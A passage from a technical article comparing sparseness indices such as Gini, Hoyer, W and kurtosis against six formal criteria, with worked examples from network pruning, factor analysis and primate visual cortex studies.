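| Cloning | [0, 1, 3, 5, 0, 1, 3, 5] | stay | 0.370 | 0.482 | 0.421 | 0.472 | 0.289 |
| Bill Gates | [0, 1, 3, 20] | rise | 0.815 | 0.865 | 0.649 | 0.646 | 0.952 |
| Babies | [0, 1, 3, 5, 0] | rise | 0.578 | 0.671 | 0.537 | 0.578 | 0.577 |

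One example can show that an index fails a criterion, but not that it meets it. κ4 gives the correct result in the Robin Hood row but fails that criterion on other vectors. When 0.01 moves from the middle value of [0.3, 1, 2] to the smallest, κ4 should fall, but it rises from 0.656 to 0.659. This happens because the transfer reduces the sum of squares in the denominator but barely changes the numerator, which is dominated by the largest value.

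### What the comparison found

Only the Gini index met all six criteria in the preprint. The Hoyer index came second, failing only Cloning. The next table gives the results for six of the preprint's fifteen measures, with one entry corrected, and adds four other indices.

| Index | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of zeros | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
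| L1 with a minus sign | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| L2/L1 | yes | yes | yes (corrected) | no | yes | no |
| κ4 | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hoyer index | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gini index | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Added:* n × κ4 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Added:* length-corrected W | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| *Added:* W | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
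| *Added:* PQ index with L1 and L2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The "yes" under Babies for the Hoyer index and length-corrected W doesn't hold for a vector with a single non-zero value. Both indices already give that vector the maximum score of 1, so adding a silent unit can't raise it.

L1 satisfies only the Rising Tide property. It is 9 for both [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 2, 3, 4], even though activity is more evenly spread in the second, so it is unsuitable as a score for comparing finished codes. It can still work as a training penalty, because the other term in the training objective stops the network from simply shrinking everything.

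Some indices fail criteria only because they lack a factor for the vector's length, n. When multiplied by n, κ4 fails only Robin Hood. The number of zeros fails Cloning because it doubles when the vector is cloned, but the share of zeros does not change.

Hurley and Rickard also tested the measures on random vectors of zeros and ones, increasing the probability of zero. κ4 hardly rose until the vectors were already very sparse, because it equals 1/k for a vector with k ones. With 100 units, κ4 rises only from 0.01 to 0.02 as the number of active units drops from 100 to 50, but from 0.5 to 1 as that number drops from two to one. W and Gini rise steadily because both equal the share of zeros for such vectors.

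### Why W meets all six criteria

W was not among the fifteen measures, but it rises whenever the coefficient of variation (CV) rises. We can therefore check four criteria by working out how the change each one describes affects the mean and the standard deviation.

1. Robin Hood: moving an amount α from a value x to a smaller value y keeps the mean the same. It changes the sum of squares by −2α(x − y − α), which is negative as long as x stays ahead. The standard deviation, the CV and W therefore fall.
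2. Scaling: the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor, so the CV stays the same.
3. Rising Tide: the mean grows and the standard deviation does not, so the CV falls.
4. Cloning: neither the mean nor the standard deviation changes.

The remaining properties follow from two theorems in Hurley and Rickard's paper. The first is that any measure that meets Robin Hood and Scaling also meets Bill Gates. For example, moving half of each smaller value in [0, 1, 3, 5] to the largest gives [0, 0.5, 1.5, 7]. This is Robin Hood in reverse, so the score rises. Doubling every value then gives [0, 1, 3, 14] without changing the score. This vector differs from the original only in its larger top value, so increasing that value alone raises the score.

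The second theorem is that Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning together imply Babies. For example, cloning [1, 3] to get [1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3] leaves the score unchanged. Sharing the last copy equally between the other two gives [1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 4.5, 0, 0], which has a higher score. Rescaling this gives [1, 3, 1, 3, 0, 0], which is a clone of [1, 3, 0], so [1, 3, 0] scores higher than [1, 3].

The theorems can also be used to check published claims. In *Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied the six criteria to negative entropy, a measure used to detect faults in bearings. They found that it met Robin Hood, Scaling, Rising Tide and Cloning. Their text leaves out Babies and their table marks Bill Gates as a failure, but by the theorems, a measure that meets those four must meet both.

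Maronidis and colleagues prove the result for W differently, by showing that a whole family of indices meets all six criteria. They define each index as the sum of the differences between all pairs of values, each difference raised to a power p, divided by n times the sum of the values, each raised to the same power. With p = 1 this is the Gini index, and with p = 2 it is exactly W, so the two differ only in whether the values and their differences are squared. For [0, 1, 3, 5] the squared differences add up to 59, and W is 59/(4 × 35) = 0.421.

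### A wrong entry for L2/L1

According to the preprint, L2/L1 fails Rising Tide and the Hoyer index meets it. These claims can't both be true, because the Hoyer index rises whenever L2/L1 rises for vectors with the same number of entries, and Rising Tide involves adding a constant to every value, which doesn't change the number of entries.

The entry for L2/L1 is the wrong one. Let s1 be the sum of the values, s2 the sum of their squares and α the added constant. Rising Tide requires

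√(s2 + 2α·s1 + n·α²) / (s1 + n·α) < √s2 / s1.

Squaring both sides, cross-multiplying, cancelling and dividing by α reduces this to

(s1² − n·s2)(2·s1 + n·α) < 0.

The second factor is always positive. The first equals −n² times the variance, so it is negative unless all the values are equal, which the criterion excludes. L2/L1 therefore always meets Rising Tide. The preprint's inequality is correct after cross-multiplying, but there is an error in its solution for α, which leads to a condition that no positive α can satisfy. The preprint's own test vectors contradict this condition, since L2/L1 falls from 0.657 for [1, 3, 5] to 0.637 for [1.5, 3.5, 5.5].

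With the correction, L2/L1 and the Hoyer index differ only on the Babies criterion, where the adjustment for length matters. The measures ranked first and second stay the same.

### The pq-mean and the PQ index

The claim that only the Gini index meets all six criteria comes from the preprint. In the journal version, also from 2009, Hurley and Rickard report that two measures do, the Gini index and the pq-mean. The pq-mean is minus the ratio of a power mean with exponent p ≤ 1 to one with exponent q > 1. With p = 1 and q = 2 it equals −√a, which ranks all vectors as W does, even when their lengths differ. The journal version therefore covers W in effect, though it doesn't name it.

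The same measure later returned under another name. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, define the PQ index as 1 plus the pq-mean. For L1 and L2 it is

PQ = 1 − L1/(√n × L2) = 1 − √a,

which is 0.239 for [0, 1, 3, 5]. This is the Hoyer index without its factor √n/(√n − 1), and removing that factor is what makes it meet Cloning. The price is that its maximum depends on the length and is only 0.5 for four values. Diao and colleagues introduce it as the first measure based on norms (quantities such as L1 and L2) to meet all six criteria, but later acknowledge that Hurley and Rickard had already proved this for a similar form.

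They also show that the Robin Hood property holds when p is at most 1 and q is at least 1, provided they are not both 1, and can fail otherwise. This explains the result for kurtosis, because n × κ4 is built from the same kind of ratio with p = 2 and q = 4, so p is above 1.

Diao and colleagues wanted an index that meets Cloning because they were pruning networks, which means removing weights and retraining over several rounds. Each round leaves fewer weights, so scores from different rounds come from vectors of different lengths. They use the index to decide how many weights to remove. With L1 and L2 and their default settings, the rule removes a share W = 1 − a of the weights. For weights with a Gaussian distribution around zero, this would be about 36% per round, whereas the methods they compared it with always remove 20%. In an image-classification test, their method needed about 10 rounds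 to reach a performance that the standard method reached after about 25.

The case for removing the weights below the cut rests on the experiments, because the bound used to derive the rule does not show that those weights are unimportant. At the default settings, the bound implies only that the number of non-zero weights is at least the effective number.

*Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) applies the same criteria to measures of how unequally a model treats different groups of people. The Gini and PQ indices meet all six criteria, but the largest difference between any two groups meets only Cloning and Bill Gates.

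Indices that satisfy all six properties can still perform differently. Maronidis and colleagues compressed sparse vectors of 100 values into fewer random measurements, then looked for the sparsest vector that agreed with the measurements. They repeated this with indices from their family that had different powers p. Powers between 2 and 7 gave the smallest errors in almost all conditions, and p = 1, the Gini index, was never the best on average.

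### Should an index have to meet Cloning?

Apart from the exception under Babies, W and Gini differ from the Hoyer index and length-corrected W only on Cloning. Pastor and colleagues make Cloning an axiom, while Hurley and Rickard call it "somewhat controversial". Hurley and Rickard also point out that it makes no difference when all vectors have the same length, in which case the Hoyer index meets every criterion that still applies.

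Their main argument for Cloning is that the score should settle as an experimenter draws more values from the same distribution. But an index can settle this way without meeting Cloning exactly. In their test with values from a Poisson distribution, the Hoyer index converged as well as the Gini index did. Duplicating a vector of four values lowers H by 23%, but the drop is only 3% for 100 values and 1% for 1,000.

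An index that meets Cloning, such as W, can still vary with sample size, because a larger sample contains new values rather than copies of the old ones. For independent Gaussian values, W averages 0.27 in samples of four and 0.36 in samples of 100. Length-corrected W has the same average at both sizes. It can therefore be the better choice for small samples of a larger population, even though it fails Cloning.

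Cloning also conflicts with a convenient scale that many users want, in which a vector with one active unit scores 1 at any length. An index that met both requirements would have to give [1, 0] and its clone [1, 0, 1, 0] a score of 1. It would then score [1, 0, 1, 0] the same as [1, 0, 0, 0], which has half as many active units.

The better index depends on what should count as equally sparse when the number of units differs. If 10% of the units in a layer are active at equal strength, W and Gini are 0.9 whether the layer has 10, 100 or 1,000 units, while H falls from 1 to 0.76 and 0.71. W or Gini is therefore better for comparing the share of active units across layers of different widths. A measure of how close an explanation atom comes to being a single neuron should instead give a perfect match the same score in every layer. For a perfect match, H and length-corrected W are 1 at all three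 widths, while W and Gini rise from 0.9 to 0.99 and 0.999 only because the layer is wider.

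## When two indices rank the same data in opposite orders

H and W rank single vectors of the same length in the same order, so their rankings can differ only when the vectors differ in length or when the analyst averages over many vectors. The Gini index, L0 and kurtosis can reverse that order even for vectors of equal length. An analyst can check for the cause of each kind of reversal.

### Different lengths

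Suppose a narrow layer has 5 of its 16 units active (31%) and a wide layer has 2,500 of its 10,000 units active (25%), with all active units responding at equal strength. The wide layer is sparser by W, at 0.750 against 0.688 for the narrow layer, but the narrow layer is sparser by H, at 0.588 against 0.505.

The factor √n/(√n − 1) in the formula H = (1 − √a) × √n/(√n − 1) causes the reversal. Without it, the scores would be 0.441 for the narrow layer and 0.500 for the wide one, the same order as W. The factor raises the narrow layer's score by a third and the wide layer's by only 1%. Correcting W for length also raises the scores of short vectors more, but the increase is only 7% for 16 values, which is too little to change the order here (0.733 for the narrow layer and 0.750 for the wide one).

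A reader who has only the published values of H can divide each by its factor and compare the results. An analyst with the activations can also draw many random samples of 16 units from the wide layer and average H across the samples. The average is about 0.68, higher than the narrow layer's 0.588, so the wide layer is sparser once the lengths match.

Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, checked whether population size affected sparseness scores in recordings from the primary visual cortex of monkeys, using kurtosis about the mean, minus 3, as their index. A population of 66 neurons recorded at the same time scored 2.24 for images of gratings, while populations of 10 neurons, each taken from a different recording session, scored −0.72. The difference appears to come from population size rather than the recording method, because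 the scores of the two kinds of population agreed closely when they drew random sets of 10 from the 66 neurons. Kurtosis depends on rare extreme responses, and a small population contains too few of them for a good estimate.

Small samples tend to have a lower kurtosis but a higher H than large samples from the same distribution. The two indices can therefore rank two populations of different sizes in opposite orders, even if their responses have the same distribution.

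### Averages over many units

Even when vectors have the same length, the two indices can rank methods in opposite orders if scores are averaged across units. Suppose two methods each produce a large set of units, scored over the same large number of inputs. With method X, half the units have an activity ratio a of 0.01 and the other half have 0.64. With method Y, every unit has a = 0.30.

| | Mean a | Mean W | Mean H |
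|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.55 |
| Method Y | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.45 |

Method Y is sparser by mean W, but method X is sparser by mean H. For long vectors, W is 1 − a and H is 1 − √a, and √a rises steeply near zero and more slowly at larger a. Compared with a unit of method Y, a very selective unit of method X scores 0.45 higher in H and a broadly responding one scores 0.25 lower. In W, the gain is 0.29 and the loss is 0.34. For a given mean a, differences in selectivity between units therefore raise mean H but do not change mean W.

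The size of this reward follows from the definition of variance:

(mean of √a)² = mean of a − variance of √a.

For X the right-hand side is 0.325 − 0.1225 = 0.2025, so X gets the same mean H as a method whose units all have a = 0.2025. If a paper reports only mean W and mean H, a reader can rearrange the formula to detect whether the units differ in a. For long vectors, the variance of √a is (1 − mean W) − (1 − mean H)², which is 0.1225 for X and 0 for Y. For shorter vectors, the reader first needs to divide mean H by √n/(√n − 1).

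Mean W is the right choice for measuring how many inputs engage a typical unit, because n·a is the effective number of inputs to which a unit responds. By that standard, Y is slightly sparser. If the aim is to find very selective units, a histogram would be better than either mean, and it would show that X has many and Y has none.

Comparing medians removes the conflict between H and W. At a fixed length the two indices order the units identically, so the same unit is in the middle for both. With an even number of units, this requires taking one of the two middle units rather than averaging them. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno reported medians for a different reason, because a few very high scores pulled up the mean. But a median can be unstable when the units form two groups. If 51% of X's units had a = 0.01, the median W would be 0.99, and if 49% did, it would be 0.36.

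Published comparisons often use a plain mean. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models*, for example, averages *a* over each network's hidden neurons. The resulting ranking of networks matches the ranking by mean *W* but might not match the ranking by mean *H*.

A weighted mean can change the order again. Suppose one factor accounts for 91% of the explained variance and has a sparseness of 0.2, while three minor factors account for 3% each and have a sparseness of 0.9. The plain mean is 0.73, but the mean weighted by explained variance is 0.26. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights so that many weak, sparse factors cannot produce a high mean when a few dominant factors are dense.

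### Small background values

For single vectors of equal length, H and W always rank codes in the same order, but the Gini index may rank them differently. For example, H and W rate a code with one response of 9 and nine responses of 1 as sparser than a code with five responses of 1 and five of 0, while the Gini index rates the second code as sparser.

| Code | L0 | Gini | W | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
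| One 9, nine 1s | 10 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.585 |
| Five 1s, five 0s | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.428 |

W and H rank the code with one strong response as sparser, while Gini and L0 rank the other code as sparser. W and H depend on the squares of the values, and the single 9 accounts for 90% of the sum of squares but only half of the plain sum. The nine small responses therefore have little effect on W and H, but they count as half of the activity in the Gini index.

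Hurley and Rickard regard this as a strength of the Gini index. They argue that large values should get less weight than small ones, because otherwise a change in a small value would hardly affect the score. In their formula, the smallest of ten values has a weight of 0.95 and the largest a weight of 0.05. This weighting is reasonable if the small values are real responses, but if they are measurement noise, the score depends heavily on that noise.

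The Lorenz curve, from which the Gini index is calculated, shows whether such a conflict is possible. It plots the cumulative share of activity from the weakest unit to the strongest. In the code with one strong response, the weakest half of the units contributes 28% of the activity and the weakest 90% contributes 50%. In the half-active code, these shares are 0% and 80%. The two curves cross at about 69% of the units, so neither code is more unequal over the whole range.

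If the curves of two equally long vectors do not cross, a series of Robin Hood transfers and a rescaling can turn the vector with the lower curve into the other one. Every index that meets the Robin Hood and Scaling criteria, including H, W and Gini, must then rank the two vectors in the same order. When the curves do cross, the order depends on the index, and the analyst has to decide whether the weak responses count as activity. If, for example, the analyst sets every value below 20% of a code's largest response to zero, the first code is left with a single active unit and the second code does not change. All four measures then rate the first code as sparser.

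### The generalised Hoyer index

Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues complain that H gives small values too much weight, which is the opposite of Hurley and Rickard's complaint. They work in factor analysis, which explains many observed variables, such as test scores, by a few hidden factors. Each factor has a loading on each variable, and it is easiest to interpret when only a few loadings are large. They point out that a vector with 95% of its mass in one entry has an H of only about 0.7, although most statisticians would consider it ideal.

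This figure depends on the meaning of "mass". For ten loadings, nine of them small and equal, H is 0.70 if the largest has 95% of the sum of squares and 0.98 if it has 95% of the sum of magnitudes. Squares are the natural choice in factor analysis because they correspond to explained variance. But in the first case the nine small loadings make up 41% of the sum of magnitudes, so whether they are negligible is again a matter of judgement.

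To reduce their influence, Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues replace L1 and L2 with norms of higher order. Lp is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the magnitudes, and the generalised Hoyer index is

(n^(1/p − 1/q) − Lp/Lq) / (n^(1/p − 1/q) − 1), with 1 ≤ p < q.

With p = 1 and q = 2 this is H. They recommend p = 2 and q = 4, which still gives 0 when all magnitudes are equal and 1 when only one value is non-zero.

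| Vector of ten values | Gini | H | Generalised, p = 2 and q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the sum of squares in one value | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| One 9, nine 1s | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Five 1s, five 0s | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The new index gives the concentrated vectors high scores, as its inventors wanted. But on the Gini index, even the "ideal" vector scores slightly lower for sparseness than one with half its values active.

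The index equals the older PQ index of Diao and colleagues, for the same p and q, multiplied by a factor that makes the maximum 1 for vectors of every length. With p = 2 and q = 4, it ranks vectors of equal length exactly as κ4 does, the older version of kurtosis that Hurley and Rickard tested, so both fail the Robin Hood criterion on the same vectors.

The generalised index is also more sensitive to length than H. It is 0.505 for the layer with 5 of 16 units active and 0.325 for the layer with 2,500 of 10,000 active. It therefore ranks the two layers in the same order as H, with about twice the gap, and in the opposite order to W.

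If q grows further while p stays fixed, the index approaches a useful value based on the largest magnitude. But if both grow together, the score approaches 1 for any vector with a single largest value, even a nearly uniform one such as [1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9]. Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues put the start of this saturation at a p of about 15 to 20. Their choice of q = 4 has a precedent in Quartimax, a 1954 method that finds factors by maximizing a sum of fourth powers.

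The order matters in practice when Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues use sparseness to choose among rotations of a set of factors. Rotation changes the loadings but not how well the model fits, so analysts need some other way to choose. The overall score that Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues use combines sparseness with the share of variance explained. That share is the same for every rotation of a given model, so sparseness alone decides the ranking. On a classic set of 24 psychological tests, the three best rotations had sparseness scores of 0.520, 0.519 and 0.517. With gaps this small, another index could easily reverse the order. The paper treats all rotations within 5% of the best overall score as tied, then chooses the one that breaks the fewest rules for a simple pattern of loadings.

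### A constant offset

The vector [1, 1, 1, 5] is [0, 0, 0, 4] with 1 added to every value, as a constant background firing rate would do.

| Vector | W | H | Gini | Kurtosis about the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 0, 4] | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2.33 |
| [1, 1, 1, 5] | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.33 |
| [0, 0, 4, 4] | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The offset lowers W, H and Gini but leaves kurtosis unchanged, because kurtosis depends only on deviations from the mean, and the mean rises by the same amount as every value. So [1, 1, 1, 5] is sparser than [0, 0, 4, 4] by kurtosis and less sparse by the other three. κ4 does not subtract the mean, so it falls with the offset, from 1 to 0.80. Any report of "kurtosis" should therefore specify the version.

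An analyst can detect this cause by subtracting each vector's smallest value and scoring again. If the order changes, it depended on the offset. Whether the subtraction is justified depends on what the analyst wants to measure. Background spikes use energy and reach the next neuron, so they belong in a measure of total activity, but they may not reflect how selective a neuron is.

The choice is harder when some inputs push a neuron below its spontaneous rate. In that case, Rolls and Tovee suggest measuring responses from the neuron's lowest rate. The next table shows this and three other treatments for a neuron that has a spontaneous rate of 4 and fires at rates of 1, 4, 4 and 12 in response to four inputs.

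| Treatment | Values to score | W | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rates | [1, 4, 4, 12] | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Change from the lowest rate | [0, 3, 3, 11] | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Size of the change from the spontaneous rate | [3, 0, 0, 8] | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Increases only, with decreases set to zero | [0, 0, 0, 8] | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A second neuron with no spontaneous activity and rates of [0, 0, 6, 6] has W = 0.50 under all four treatments. The first neuron is therefore less selective than the second in the upper two rows and more selective in the lower two, so the choice of treatment can reverse the ranking even when the index stays the same.

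### Signs, centring and rectifying

In the last row, H reaches its maximum because the analyst has rectified the responses (set negative values to zero), which discards the neuron's decrease in firing. *Distinct inhibitory neurons differently shape neuronal codes for sound intensity* rectifies fluorescence signals after subtracting the response to silence. The score then describes only how selectively sounds excite a neuron, so a neuron excited by one sound and suppressed by all the others gets the same score as a neuron excited by one sound and unaffected by the others.

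Taking magnitudes counts decreases as activity. This suits a code in which negative values carry information, such as the weights of a dictionary element, but it changes how adding a constant affects the score. Hurley and Rickard state the Rising Tide criterion for magnitudes, where adding a constant always lowers the score of an uneven vector. If the constant is added to signed values, the score can rise. For example, adding 1 to [−1, −1, −1, 3] gives [0, 0, 0, 4], which raises W from 0.25 to 0.75.

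Centring, which means subtracting the mean from every value, creates signed values from data that had none. Take a vector of zeros and ones in which a share f of the values is 1. Its W is 1 − f before centring. After centring, the mean magnitude is 2f(1 − f) and the mean square is f(1 − f), so a = 4f(1 − f) and

W = (1 − 2f)².

After centring, which subtracts a unit's mean response, W is 0.64 both for a unit that responds with equal strength to a tenth of the inputs and for one that responds that way to nine tenths, so W no longer distinguishes them. Kurtosis has the same weakness. Centring can also reverse an order. Before centring, [0, 0, 4, 4] has W = 0.50 and [0, 4, 4, 4] has W = 0.25. Afterwards the values are 0 and 0.25. Standardising each unit's responses before computing lifetime sparseness centres every unit, because it includes subtracting the mean.

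The error is worse if the formula does not take the absolute value of each entry. *Quick and Consistent Sparsity Estimation for Streaming Images with Noise* (2023) defines a "Hoyer index" that uses the absolute value of the sum instead of the sum of the absolute values, which H uses. The two sums are equal when all values have the same sign, and the paper assumes this for the anomalies it measures, such as solar flares. For centred data the sum is always zero, so the formula gives √n/(√n − 1) for every vector, whether sparse or dense. This value is 2 for four entries and 1.01 for 10,000, so a reader could mistake the result for almost perfect sparseness when the vector is long.

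### Whether H measures skewness

Skewness is the mean cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is positive when a distribution has a long tail of high values. In *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods*, Weine, Carbonetto and colleagues (2026) remark that H is "arguably measuring skewness, rather than sparsity". They still use H because it does not depend on scale, and their model fits equally well after any rescaling of its components.

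The remark is fair if sparsity means having many zeros, since the code with one 9 and nine 1s has an H of 0.585 but no zeros. It is wrong about skewness in the technical sense. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change skewness, so it is 1.15 for both [0, 0, 0, 4] and [1, 1, 1, 5], while H falls from 1 to 0.49. For [0, 0, 4, 4], skewness is 0 and H is 0.59. At a fixed length, H depends only on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

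Weine and colleagues factorise tables of counts using a setting, c, that determines whether the components add up (large c) or combine more like multiplication (small c). In simulated tables, mean H rose almost steadily with c, whichever value of c had generated the data. The components therefore became more uneven on average, but they did not necessarily contain more zeros. The mean covers only five components, and the fitting procedure encourages one of them to be a baseline present in all samples. Scores for the separate components would show whether the trend is general or comes mainly from the baseline.

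Some neuroscientists use skewness itself as the index. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) trained models of neurons in two visual areas of the monkey brain and used them to predict each neuron's responses to 1.2 million images. They measured lifetime sparseness as the skewness of these responses and classed neurons as non-sparse if it was below 2.0, the skewness of an exponential distribution. Neurons with a higher baseline rate tended to have less skewed responses.

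Skewness suits this comparison because it does not change when a constant is added to all of a neuron's responses. The link with the baseline must therefore come from the shape of the distributions. Karantzas and colleagues found that neurons with a raised baseline respond both above and below it. If they had calculated W from absolute rates, the formula alone would have produced part of the link, because a higher baseline lowers W even when the shape stays the same.

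### Choosing a second index as a check

A second index is a useful check only if it could have given a different order. *Inhibition in the auditory brainstem enhances signal representation and regulates gain* compares auditory nerve fibres with the bushy cells that receive their signals, measuring how sparse each cell's firing is over time. Its main index is based on variance, but it also uses kurtosis and a count of time bins above 15 spikes per second. The bushy cells were sparser by all three. These measures could have given different orders, because kurtosis is unaffected by a constant background rate and the count ignores how far a response exceeds the threshold.

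## Units or inputs: what studies of visual cortex concluded

For many years, most of the evidence that the visual cortex uses a sparse code came from lifetime sparseness. A single electrode can record how one neuron responds to many images, but not how many neurons respond to one image. The theory, however, is mostly about population sparseness. In a conference poster, Berkes and colleagues attribute two expected benefits of sparse codes to population sparseness: greater storage in associative memories and easier detection of features that occur together. Low energy use is the only benefit they attribute to lifetime sparseness alone. How well the recordings support the theory therefore depends on how closely the two scores are related.

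### Codes with opposite scores

In 2001 Willmore and Tolhurst tested this relation on several biologically inspired coding schemes for natural images. They measured population sparseness in three ways: kurtosis across units, the Treves–Rolls measure, and activity sparseness, which is the share of units that stay below a threshold. For lifetime sparseness they used the kurtosis of each unit's responses across images, the most common measure at the time.

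The three population measures agreed closely, but lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with population sparseness. The clearest case was Gabor-like codes, whose units respond to small striped patches, much as simple cells do. Their population sparseness was rather low, although many researchers had assumed it was high because these codes have high lifetime kurtosis. Principal components, a code that few would have called sparse, had the highest population sparseness.

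Principal component analysis describes each image by its position along a series of directions. The images vary most along the first direction, the second captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Natural images vary mainly in their coarse patterns of light and dark, so the first few components have large values for almost every image and the many later ones have small values. Each image therefore appears to engage only a few units, which are nearly always the same ones.

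Two invented codes of ten units show how sparseness scores across units can differ from scores across images. In the "dominant unit" code, the first unit responds to every image with 9 or −9, and the others respond with 1 or −1. In the "contrast" code, all units respond with equal strength to any one image. Their responses are 10 or −10 to the tenth of the images that have high contrast, and 1 or −1 to the rest. In both codes, each unit gives positive and negative responses equally often.

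| Code | Lifetime kurtosis, minus 3 | Population W | Largest unit's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant unit | −2.0 | 0.64 | 90% |
| Contrast | 5.4 | 0 | 10% |

The dominant-unit code has the lowest possible lifetime kurtosis, because the strength of each unit's response never changes, but its population sparseness is fairly high. The contrast code has high lifetime kurtosis and no population sparseness. Differences in contrast between natural images could similarly, but more weakly, raise the lifetime kurtosis of Gabor-like filters without making fewer of them respond to an image.

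### Dispersal

The last column of the table gives a simple measure of dispersal, which is how evenly the units share activity over a whole set of images. Dispersal is high in the contrast code and low in the dominant-unit code. A code needs both population sparseness and dispersal for different images to activate different small groups of units.

Willmore, Watters and Tolhurst, in *A comparison of natural-image-based models of simple-cell coding*, measured both properties for principal components and for the sparse-coding model of Olshausen and Field. They found that the scores depended heavily on details that have little to do with the coding principle:

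- Preparing the images by taking logarithms or by whitening, which brings coarse and fine detail to similar strength, strongly affected both sparseness and dispersal.
- Principal-component filters that covered a small area appeared sparser than those that covered a large one.
- Normalising the means and variances of the filters changed the dispersal scores.

After allowing for these influences, Willmore and colleagues found the Olshausen–Field code somewhat sparser than principal components, but by less than they had expected. The two models differed clearly only in dispersal. The first-place ranking of principal components in the 2001 comparison may therefore depend on how the images were prepared. Whitening, for example, shrinks the coarse patterns that make the first components dominant.

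Dividing each unit's responses by their standard deviation removes the dominance. In the dominant-unit code, all magnitudes then become 1 and population W falls from 0.64 to 0. With this normalisation, the score measures whether an image drives some units unusually strongly relative to their own usual range of responses. Without it, the score measures how the total activity is spread across units. Two papers that report "population sparseness" may therefore have measured different things.

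### The same neurons for every image

Neurons in the cortex also differ in overall activity. Lehky and colleagues give the example of a population in which, whatever the stimulus, 99 neurons fire at 10 spikes per second and one fires at 100. The population looks sparse, but its response carries no information about the stimulus. How sparse it looks depends on the index. Its kurtosis minus 3 is 95, compared with 0 for a Gaussian distribution, but its W is only 0.40.

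Lehky and colleagues checked whether such differences explained their results from inferotemporal cortex by dividing each neuron's responses by its mean rate and recalculating population sparseness. This division leaves the lifetime scores unchanged.

| Median score | Lifetime | Population | Population after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis, minus 3 | 1.88 | 9.61 | 7.98 |
| Length-corrected W | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

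Population sparseness exceeded lifetime sparseness by both indices, before and after the division. A smaller 2007 study by Franco and colleagues had found the two equal in the same part of the brain. The apparent cause of the gap depends on the index. After the division, 79% of the gap remains by kurtosis, which suggests that mean rates matter little, but only 26% remains by W, so by that index mean rates account for most of it. Lehky and colleagues, who relied mainly on kurtosis, attributed most of the gap to differences in how widely the neurons' responses vary.

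Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno later proposed a direct test for codes that keep using the same neurons. They correlate the responses of all neurons to one image with their responses to another, then average the correlation over all pairs of images. This average, which they call the pseudosparseness index, is 0 if each image activates a different random set of neurons and 1 if the pattern of activity is always the same.

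In 15 sets of recordings from seven areas of monkey cortex, the index ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. For 66 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), it was 0.78 for both gratings and natural images. The neurons' average responses to the two kinds of image had a correlation of 0.987, so the same neurons were the most active for both. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno conclude that some earlier reports of sparse coding may have measured pseudosparseness instead.

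Their model suggests that much of the correlation comes from spontaneous activity. When every model neuron had the same spontaneous rate instead of its own, the index fell from 0.74 to 0.33. This weakens their conclusion that high pseudosparseness means the population transmits much less information. Adding a fixed background rate to each neuron raises the correlation between the responses to two images but does not change the difference between them, so the images remain as easy to tell apart unless the background also adds noise. A high index is good evidence that a high population sparseness score does not come from a different set of neurons responding to each image, but it is weaker evidence that the population transmits little information.

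### Estimating population sparseness one neuron at a time

An analyst working with a model can compute every unit's response to every input. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, for example, applies the same formula across 256 model neurons and across 1,000 image patches. An experimenter who records from single neurons has to assemble the responses of many neurons to one input from separate sessions, or infer them from each neuron's responses across inputs.

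Inferring one kind of sparseness from the other requires strong assumptions. Berkes and colleagues state that average lifetime and population sparseness are identical if the units are statistically independent. Independence is not enough, because the units of the dominant-unit code can be independent while the code's average lifetime and population scores are very different. The units must also have similar response distributions, or the analyst must rescale their responses.

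Neurons recorded in separate sessions can be combined into a population response to an image only if every neuron has seen that image. Lehky and colleagues tested each neuron with 1,271 images on average, but only 806 of these were common to all 674 neurons. Recording neurons separately also misses any random fluctuations that they share. In a simulation of the experiment, a realistic correlation of 0.05 between these fluctuations lowered population sparseness by 1.8%, and a correlation of 0.2 lowered it by 6.7%. Both reductions are small compared with the gap between population and lifetime sparseness.

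Missing neurons are a bigger problem. An electrode detects a neuron only when it fires, so the recorded sample favours active neurons. If the recorded neurons have a = 0.5 and the electrode missed an equal number of silent ones, the true a is 0.25, and W rises from 0.5 to 0.75. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) cites an estimate that 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a four-wire electrode in the hippocampus. Experimenters typically identify one to five units per electrode, although some units combine several neurons.

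Imaging many neurons at once avoids the need to combine sessions. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports imaging of about 1,000 neurons in each of two awake monkeys. For a typical natural image, only about 0.5% of the neurons responded at more than half of their own maximum, which was far sparser than earlier single-neuron recordings had suggested.

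### Recordings from ferrets and monkeys

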